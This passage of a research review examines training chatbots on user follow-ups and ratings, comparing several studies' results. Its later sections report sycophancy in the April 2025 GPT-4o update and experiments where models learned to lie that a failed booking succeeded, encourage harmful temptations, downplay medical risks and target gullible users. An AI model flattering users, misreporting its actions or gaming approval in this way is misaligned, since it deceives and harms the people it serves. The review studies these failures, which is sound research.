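| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Wins against logged answers |
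|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| After SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7 |
| After selective self-distillation | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 77.5 |
| Ministral3-14B | 65.9 | 63.8 | 52.3 | 80.0 |
| After SDPO | 63.5 | 60.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| After selective self-distillation | 67.3 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 80.8 |

SDPO made both models worse on all four tests. Each result is an average over five runs, so bad luck in a single run can't explain the losses. They conflict with the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B, even on unfiltered conversations.

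The two experiments differ in ways that might matter. Li and colleagues used a different selection of conversations and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. Each team also had its own competing method to promote. A third team would need to run both versions on the same data to settle the question.

The selective version in the table works the same way but keeps only part of each follow-up. Li and colleagues had the model split the follow-up into separate points, then keep those that any fully correct answer to the original request must satisfy. In the landlord conversation, this would keep "too long" and drop the two months' notice, much like the test that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the original model. This version improved both models on three of the four tests and barely changed their MMLU-Pro scores,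 but it changed several things at once, so the selection may not explain all of the improvement.

They suspect that much real feedback is hard to use. Another language model judged whether the first follow-up in each conversation was relevant, supported by the conversation, specific and possible to act on. By its judgments, 50.4% of the real follow-ups met all four conditions, compared with 97.0% of simulated ones. Yet SDPO wasn't especially successful with simulated feedback. On MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, while Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. The models had written the logged answers themselves in that experiment, so the mismatch with GPT's answers can't explain the weak results.

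### When the teacher knows too much

Other researchers have found problems with self-distillation on reasoning tasks, where the teacher sees information such as a correct solution instead of a user's message. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports that trained models began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. These mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined. A chatbot trained on follow-ups could similarly refer to something a new user hasn't said, opening its first answer with "As you mentioned, your lease requires two months".

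The form of the extra information also matters. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) finds that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt can make the student worse than it was before training, because the teacher rewards copying. A user who pastes in her own finished email could cause this problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that the extra information should help the model learn a skill, which a correct final answer often doesn't do.

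*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) adds that this kind of training can harm models that reason at length before answering, because it discourages them from exploring alternatives. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) cites another re-evaluation in which SDPO generalised poorly to unfamiliar subjects and failed at some continual-learning tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several answers to the same request, succeeded at those tasks. None of this work used ordinary chat follow-ups, so whether SDPO has these problems when trained on conversations remains to be tested.

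Condensing the later information before the teacher sees it is one way to reduce copying. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains personal assistants while people use them, from repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. As *HindSearch* (2026) describes it, the teacher receives a short hint in plain language, and the student learns from how the hint changes the probabilities. This is close to SDPO, but it brings back a separate step, which can introduce a misreading of the user.

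### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested, with simulated users, whether SDPO could adapt a model to one person's preferences. In the first test, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries and Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. Qwen3-8B also judged the results, and favored the trained model over the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200.

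They then reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to the new ones. In a longer test with Qwen3-8B, they introduced three compatible preferences, one every 500 interactions. The simulated users disliked emojis, filler praise, and long lists with heavy formatting. The model learned each preference without losing the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users and judged the answers because smaller models had become too unreliable at both.

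These simulated users were much more helpful than real ones. They had instructions to comment briefly on the answer, and only on the preferences in their profile, so almost every follow-up contained relevant feedback. A real person who made one such comment a day would need seven weeks to provide 50. The judges had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so the results show that the model adopted a style, but not that its answers stayed correct.

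When Kleine Buening and colleagues put the user's preferences in the original model's prompt, it did about as well as the trained model, though SDPO sometimes did better. If a preference fits in a sentence, adding that sentence to the prompt is simpler than training. SDPO is more useful when the user has never stated the preference clearly. But a provider would need separate parameters for each person, or one user's dislike of lists would affect everyone else's answers.

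### The user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical argument that SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much she values each answer even if she never gives it a score. They present it as an intuition based on idealised assumptions. The argument starts with a user who chooses her follow-up according to how much she expects to gain from it:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) ) / Z(x, y)

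Here p(o | x) is how likely the follow-up is before considering the answer, and r(x, y, o) is the reward she expects if she continues with o. Z(x, y) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The argument also assumes that the model responds to the follow-up as if it were applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

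If p(o | x) is also the overall probability of the follow-up across the model's possible answers, combining the two formulas gives the average advantage of a whole answer:

average of log( π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The average is over the follow-ups the user might write, and r(x, y) is her average reward for the answer.

This is the user's reward minus a correction, log Z, that depends on the answer. In DPO, the corresponding term Z(x) depends only on the request, so it cancels when comparing two answers, but here it does not. Suppose that two follow-ups are equally likely in advance, and that after a certain answer they are worth 2 and 0 to the user. Her average reward is about 1.76 and log Z is about 1.43, so the advantage is 0.33. If a worse answer lowers both values by 10, her average reward falls to −8.24, but log Z also falls by 10, so the advantage is still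 0.33 and maximising it would not favour the better answer.

Using Bayes' rule is an even bigger problem. A user is far more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a full sentence than after a bare "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint therefore makes it more likely that the answer was a full sentence. SDPO works in this example because the model instead treats the complaint as an instruction to avoid the full sentence. The Bayesian assumption is more reasonable for praise, which is more likely after a good answer, but praise is rare in real logs.

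Even if the argument held exactly, training would aim for what this particular user wants. Suppose a model correctly tells a tenant that her landlord may keep the deposit, and she replies, "No, he can't." If the hindsight policy defers to her, training makes the correct statement less likely. If she asks how to clean a bathroom and then writes "Stop warning me about bleach", training makes the warning less likely. Her approval isn't reliable evidence of a good response either. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested an agent with simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had completed their task. Of the attempts the agent learned from, 80% were failures for which the customers had thanked it.

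Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". A request to remove a dangerous error and a request to remove a safety warning can both produce large negative advantages. They are particularly concerned about continual personalisation, because a user could gradually steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the model can judge which feedback to follow. Such a prompt might tell it to correct mistakes but keep necessary warnings. This would depend on the model recognising a harmful request even when the user presents it as an ordinary correction.

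## Whether user feedback adds information, and how to measure it

Training on follow-ups is worthwhile only if they contain information that a capable model couldn't have inferred from the request. For example, a good model could have detected that the tenant's email was too long without being told, but it couldn't have inferred how much notice her lease required.

Researchers disagree about how much information real complaints add. Liu and colleagues found that a model given the user's complaint often answered no better than one that started from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that complaints do help, but the usual tests fail to detect the improvement.

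### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 criticised answers from each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer. It wrote the informed answer from the request, the old answer and the complaint, and the fresh answer from the request alone. A reward model then scored the answers twice, once with the complaint in its input and once without. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the first answer named in each row scored higher.

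| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed against fresh | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |
| Informed against old | 89 | 61 | 84 | 46 |
| Fresh against old | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Old chatbot's next answer against its first | 58 | 25 | 74 | 29 |

The 19% and 9% are not as bad as they look, because the reward model wasn't given the complaint. Without it, the model may even score a correct detail, such as two months' notice, as an invention. The 48% is harder to explain away, because the reward model was given the complaint in that test. The complaint also affected its scores. In WildChat, the old chatbot's next answer beat its first 74% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and only 29% of the time when it wasn't.

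The comparison changes two things at once, though. GPT-4o-mini had both the complaint and the old answer when it wrote the informed version, and the old answers came from weaker models. A model that starts from a poor draft may keep much of its structure, so the harm from the draft could have roughly cancelled out the benefit of the complaint. Testing this would require a third version, written with the old answer but without the complaint.

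Many of the messages treated as complaints may also have been mislabelled. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on whole conversations, their detector was right about only 30% of the messages it labelled as negative feedback, compared with 69% in an easier test. If the real figure was close to 30%, most of the "informed" answers were responses to messages that contained no criticism.

### Training on the rewritten answers

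Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of GPT-4o-mini's answers at a time. They compared three kinds of training answers: fresh answers to random requests, fresh answers to requests whose original answer had drawn a complaint, and informed answers to such requests. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) rescales its grades so that zero represents a borderline answer, so a score can be negative. Each result after training is an average over five runs.

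| Test | Model and log | Before training | Fresh, random requests | Fresh, criticised | Informed, criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildChat | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral, LMSYS | 3.09 | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral, WildChat | 3.09 | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna, LMSYS | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
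| WildBench | Vicuna, WildChat | 26.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | Mistral, LMSYS | −19.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildBench | Mistral, WildChat | −19.0 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The last two columns show the effect of using the complaint and the old answer. On MT-Bench, the informed answers gave better results in three of four cases and made no difference in the other. On WildBench, they gave worse results every time, by 4 to 20 points, and Vicuna finished below its starting score.

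Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues write that it improved MT-Bench scores in three of the four settings, but their table shows improvement in only two. They also report that all the MT-Bench differences are statistically significant, and take this as confirmation that the content of feedback helps on that benchmark. However, their tests compare each version with the one trained on random requests, and for Mistral trained on LMSYS the significant difference is a lower score.

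Training on the feedback labels alone gave worse results. KTO training on praised and criticised answers from the logs barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the log. Mistral improved, but much less than it did from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the split between the tests. One is that correcting specific failures helps with easy questions but not with hard ones. The other is that the tests differ in how much their questions leave unsaid. MT-Bench questions average 92 tokens and WildBench questions 499, so people writing WildBench questions have usually spelled out what they want. A complaint often reveals a wish the user had not mentioned, and a model trained on answers informed by complaints may learn to guess at such wishes. Guessing can help when the request is short, but it gets in the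 way when the instructions are already complete. The second explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it, for example by comparing long and short questions within WildBench.

They also point out that ordinary users aren't trained teachers, which limits the quality of their feedback. Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026) support this. Users' comments often lacked the detail needed to act on them, and nearly every one concerned a specific output. Some participants said they started a new conversation when one went badly enough, so the worst failures may leave no complaint in the log.

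### Planting errors to get a known answer

With real complaints, it is hard to know whether the user was right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got around this by damaging good answers on purpose. They took 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers written by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then planted one error in each answer, in four different ways:

- It swapped a cause and its effect, so that higher interest rates brought about the inflation they were a response to.
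- It left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command deletes every account.
- It replaced one name with a related one, such as the wrong software library.
- It reversed some logic, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

This produced 2,000 damaged answers, each with a short simulated comment explaining the fix. A human check of 64 found that 92% were wrong. The method worked badly on creative writing, where only 59% of 32 altered answers were clearly wrong, so the main results exclude that category.

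Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each damaged answer twice, once with the comment and once without it. Because both revisions started from the same answer, this test avoids the weak-draft problem in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations from ShareLM, after filtering out complaints that would not apply to other users. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback.

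| Problems fixed | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 89% | 70% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 53% | 26% |

The paper's tables instead list 80.8% and 49.2% for the smaller model on planted errors, but the gap is large with either set of figures. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, gained only about 6 points in a smaller test, from 48.5% to 54.7%, so a weaker model doesn't always benefit more.

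These simulated comments were more helpful than most real ones. In the sample that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had labelled by hand, fewer than one in five pieces of feedback supplied a correction. They therefore also tried vaguer comments, on 100 damaged answers of each kind:

| What the comment contained | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
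| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even feedback that just said "wrong" helped, but the larger model gained only about 3 points from it. Its advantage with full feedback may also be unusual, because Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors, wrote the comments and made the revisions.

### When the judge prefers the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two revisions directly, this time without showing it the feedback. On real conversations, it chose the uninformed revision more often, even though the informed revisions had fixed more of the problems. For the larger model, it chose the uninformed revision in 55.4% of cases and the informed one in 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties. For the smaller model, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%.

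This may not be a mistake, because if both revisions fixed the problem, the uninformed one might have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where, according to their earlier check, the informed revision had fixed the problem and the uninformed one had not. In these cases the informed revision ought to win.

| Cases where only the informed revision passed | Number of cases | Judge preferred it |
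|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 215 | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 274 | 54% |

The 574 cases are 29% of the 2,000 damaged answers, which is too few to produce the gap of at least 31 points reported above. Some revisions are probably missing from one of the two calculations.

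The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. Errors are harder to recognise in revised answers because those also differ in wording, layout and detail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify the changes in the larger model's revisions, and it found more content corrections with feedback and more style changes without it. They suspect that the judge was favouring polish. Answers that they polished and then corrected still lost to answers polished twice, by 57.3% to 28.9%.

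They also found that a model judges revisions less accurately when it can't fix the original error itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% if it had needed the feedback. They speculate that feedback supplies something the models don't already know. But the gap may also arise because some errors are subtle, and therefore harder to notice and fix even for a model that knows the relevant facts.

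### How much the reply settles

The results on planted errors are good evidence that feedback helps with revision and that LLM judges can miss the improvement. On these errors, the check agreed well with human annotators (kappa of 0.81), and the right answer didn't depend on what any user believed.

The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. The check was whether a revision dealt with the user's complaint, which favours the informed revision because the model had that complaint when writing it. This measures whether the model did as the user asked. If the complaint is mistaken, a revision that accepts it can pass while a correct one fails.

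The check also agreed poorly with people on real data, with a kappa of 0.24 from only 63 usable samples. Kappa can be low even when the model and the annotator usually agree. If each passed 80% of revisions, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%. But even occasional errors matter a lot when researchers use the check to pick out a small group of cases.

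Suppose that among 1,000 conversations, both revisions fix the problem in 700, only the informed one fixes it in 200, and neither does in 100. If the check is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will select 234 conversations as cases where only the informed revision succeeded, and 72 of those (31%) will be wrong. A check that accurate would have a kappa of about 0.7 in this example, so the real selection could well contain more mistakes.

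The larger model's results are especially hard to interpret. The judge preferred its informed revision in 32.5% of all real conversations, and in 34% of those where, according to the check, only that revision had worked. We would expect such a small difference if the judge couldn't recognise a fix, or if the check had selected cases almost at random. The smaller model's figure rose from 35% to 54%, so the check probably did better than chance in its case.

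The reply also does not fully answer Liu and colleagues. Judging without the complaint may explain their 19%, but their 48% came from a reward model that was given the complaint. The weak drafts and the unreliable detector are better explanations for the 48%, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' design happens to deal with the weak drafts.

Better revisions also don't show that training on them would improve the model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, though they expect their findings to hold for training. If Gemini replaces the right software library with the wrong one and the revision changes it back, a model trained on the repaired answer learns very little, since it might well have used the right library anyway. Training is worthwhile only if many complaints point to mistakes that the model itself makes and will make again with other users.

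Bias in the judge might explain part of the losses that Liu and colleagues found on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded those answers. But they also used WildBench's own method to grade the Vicuna models trained on WildChat. This method gives the judge a checklist of 5 to 10 questions about each task. The score was 4.8 after training on fresh answers to criticised requests and 0.1 after training on informed answers. The checklists mostly cover what the request asks for, so this result fits the idea that informed training makes a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

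Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence from training in favour of feedback, claiming clear improvements "when measured at the user level". As described earlier, access to the old answer and the complaint helped with real users' requests but hardly at all on general benchmarks. Feedback may mainly teach a model what the people in the log want, and a general benchmark would miss most of that. However, their control removed the old answer along with the complaint, so it doesn't isolate the complaint's effect either.

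### Tests that resemble the training data

A trained model can also score higher because the test resembles its training data. Lin and colleagues took WildBench's 1,024 tasks from conversations collected for WildChat and kept the mix of topics similar. At their request, the WildChat team withheld those tasks from the public log, and Liu and colleagues confirm that WildBench and the public log don't share any conversations. But Lin and colleagues kept only the last conversation from each device, so earlier conversations by the same people may still be in the public log. Someone who spent weeks designing a computer game with ChatGPT could have written both the training requests and a test question.

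Arena-Hard is similarly close to LMSYS-Chat-1M, since both come from Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors compare models. People wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions by hand, but according to Liu and colleagues, the writers aimed to cover the types of question common in the LMSYS data. Whether the problem arises depends on which log a researcher pairs with which test. DRIFT, for example, used WildChat for training and WildBench for testing, while Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildChat but didn't use WildBench.

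Liu and colleagues trained on both logs, so their results allow a rough check for this. With fresh answers to random requests, Mistral scored 56.2 on WildBench after training on WildChat and 49.0 after training on LMSYS. Vicuna scored almost the same with either log. On MT-Bench, both models did slightly better with LMSYS. Most of these results fit a small advantage for familiar requests, but the logs also differ in quality, which could produce the same pattern.

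Singh, Nan and colleagues measured the effect more directly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data, for the same number of training steps. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
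|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any method for extracting feedback from follow-ups, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. That may be too strong, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would miss a general improvement in writing helpful answers. Testing the models on open-ended requests from outside the Arena would have been more informative. Singh and colleagues trained each version only once, and several of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena's leaderboard.

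They also found that requests recur from month to month. In the 197,217 single-exchange conversations they analysed, which Cohere had received from the Arena over several months, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Testing a model on the next month's requests therefore gives a new test only if researchers also remove the repeats.

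Familiarity is mainly a problem when comparing a model before and after training. It could explain much of the improvement, which researchers might otherwise credit to users. Two models trained on the same requests, one with users' complaints and one without, get the same practice, so familiarity can't easily explain why informed answers did worse than fresh ones on WildBench.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

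None of these experiments includes all the controls needed to settle the dispute. In a better one, researchers would divide the users into two groups, train on one group's conversations, and test on the other's, after removing test requests that closely match anything in training. They would also test on requests from a different service, to see whether any improvement carries over.

Next, a single model would rewrite the criticised answers using three different prompts. The first would contain only the request and the old answer, the second would add that the user was dissatisfied, and the third would instead add the user's actual complaint. The researchers would then train three copies of the same starting model, one on each set of rewrites, and repeat each training run several times.

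| Result on new users' requests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three copies improve equally | The rewriting model's skill or practice on similar requests |
| The copies trained with the complaint and with bare dissatisfaction improve equally, and more than the third | Knowing that an answer failed helps, but the user's words add nothing |
| The copy trained with the complaint improves most | The content of the complaint helps |
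| That copy wins with expert graders but not with an LLM judge | The content helps, and the judge misses it |

Experts would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. They would need to know what each user was trying to do, so another person could summarize this from the full conversation before seeing any of the new answers. The graders should record factual errors and unmet needs separately from their overall preference, so that they still record a wrong notice period in an answer they prefer for its layout.

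This would be expensive, because reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 53% from an even split takes about 2,200 comparisons, or more than 360 hours of expert time at ten minutes each. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that even a small trial of such comparisons was too hard for their annotators, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects. It would be more practical to stick to a few fields, such as tax or Python, and ask experts about specific points they can verify.

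A company could also assign the three copies to its users at random and count the complaints about each. That would be much cheaper and would test the models on their intended users. But a model can also reduce complaints by telling users what they want to hear.

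## When users approve of bad answers

A model trained on users' approval learns to produce whatever users approve of. This is a problem when users sincerely like an answer that is wrong, or bad for them or someone else.

### How sincere approval goes wrong

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why users' ratings can mislead a developer. All of these reasons could apply to the tenant who wrote "Thanks, perfect".

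A user may be unable to see the mistake. Suppose a chatbot tries to email her landlord, the attempt fails, and it tells her that the message was sent. Nothing on her screen shows the failure, so she thanks the chatbot. Simulated customers have similarly thanked an agent for tasks it hadn't completed.

She may also judge the answer before she sees its consequences. If her lease requires notice by post, she'll find out when the landlord charges her for another month. By then she has already thanked the model and ended the conversation, so the charge doesn't appear in the log.

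People also like being agreed with. If a tenant asks whether she can skip her last month's rent and let the landlord keep the deposit, "Yes, that's fair" is nicer to read than a warning about her lease. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people perceive manipulation by chatbots, reports that users often failed to notice subtle tactics such as flattery, and found some of them "pleasant".

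A user may also want something harmful. If she asks for a forged reference from a previous landlord and praises the convincing one she gets, her praise is accurate because the answer did what she wanted. The developer still shouldn't train the next model to write forgeries.

More information would correct only some of these ratings. She would take back her thanks for the email if she learned that it had failed, but she would still approve of the reference because she already knows it is forged.

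### Praise for harmful answers

Liu and colleagues found slightly higher toxicity in requests whose answers users praised, and this held in both public logs. From each log they took 1,000 user messages whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn complaints, and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective API, a program that estimates how toxic a text is. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering improper requests it could have refused.

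In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, so many of those users may have been pleased with a good answer to a clear and demanding request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise had the lowest quality, and many came from people who praised the model when it broke its safety rules.

This evidence suggests but does not establish a modest problem. A toxicity score reflects the wording of a request, so a polite request for a forged reference would score low and a novelist's request for a vicious argument would score high. An automatic detector also identified the praise, and it made the errors described earlier. Refusals were about as common before praise as elsewhere, so relief at not being refused probably explains only a small part of the praise.

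Liu and colleagues therefore trained only on complaints in their main experiments. But users also complain about good answers: Peng and colleagues found that users often react badly when a model properly refuses a request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a commercial chatbot becoming too agreeable began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The release finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

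OpenAI published two accounts within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail about the training.

According to that later account, OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user between conversations). This is OpenAI's own description, and there's little reason to doubt it.

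OpenAI was more tentative about the cause. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

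In an invented example, the primary reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.7 for a flattering one, while the users' ratings are 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The primary reward is unchanged and still favours honesty, but flattery earns a higher total reward once user ratings have more than a quarter of the weight. Two changes that each shift 15% of the weight towards pleasing users would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make flattery score higher than honesty.

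To find out whether this is what happened, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with every change except the ratings and measure how sycophantic it was. It reported no such experiment and didn't disclose the weights. Its two accounts also leave unclear how it had used ratings before. In the first, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models, but in the second it called the reward based on them an addition. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI used real users' ratings as a reward and released a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause.

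### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy.

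OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The group seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this failure. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. If ratings push a model towards flattery because people like being flattered, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test of whether people like the model.

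OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It said it would pay more attention to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it had said it was changing how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

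It is hard to tell how far these promises have changed the training of OpenAI's 2026 models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an OpenAI safety report from July, lists information that users "provide or generate" in its description of the training data, but that description doesn't mention rewards based on users' ratings. The contents list has no separate section on sycophancy, though the sections on conversations about mental health and on misaligned behaviour in simulated ChatGPT traffic could each cover some of it. Cox reported in September that OpenAI also uses contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers, partly to make it flatter people less.

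The system card describes a test that suits the problem better than a fixed set of questions. In this test, called deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow training, has the new model write a new final answer to each, and labels the results with software. For the largest GPT-5.6 model, the simulation predicted that the share of responses breaking OpenAI's mental-health rules would fall from about 0.03% under the previous model to 0.02%. These figures don't measure flattery, but a company could use the same method to look for it without asking users whether they liked the answers.

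### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI's case involved real people but was not a controlled experiment. Williams and colleagues ran such experiments in 2024, though without real people. Most used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training.

The researchers built four settings in which they expected users' approval to be a bad guide to the quality of an answer. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 openings for the conversations, so that the model being trained would never see the same one twice.

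| Setting | The situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and only the model can see the error | To claim success, or to avoid the subject |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure about doing something risky for the first time | To play down the risk |
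| Political-questions | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Training took place in rounds, as it might if a company kept retraining its chatbot on new ratings:

1. The current model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The developer ignores the rest.
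4. KTO trains the model on these labels, and the next round begins with the updated model.

At the start, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some action-advice conversations and a strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Williams and colleagues report that in one set of therapy-talk experiments, the rate of harmful answers reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

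The booking conversations show most clearly how a rating can reward deception. In one, a user wants a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The tool returns an error and an instruction not to give false information. The trained model replies that it has "successfully booked a table". The simulated user can't see the error and is delighted, so the lie gets a better rating than an honest report would. In other conversations, the model asks for more details as if no error had occurred, or suggests that the trip might not be a good idea.

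Action-advice had a different built-in fault. If a simulated user took the risk, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of medication, the model encouraged them to trust their gut. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it isolates what happens when users give ratings before the harm occurs.

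### Harm aimed at a small minority

In these first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that the model could use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. Most people in a real therapy-like conversation would probably object if a chatbot encouraged them to steal or relapse, so the researchers repeated therapy-talk with a mix of gameable and other users. The model received a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

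Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful advice and behaved appropriately with the rest. Williams and colleagues illustrated this by giving the trained model two almost identical conversations with a man who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When the profile described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

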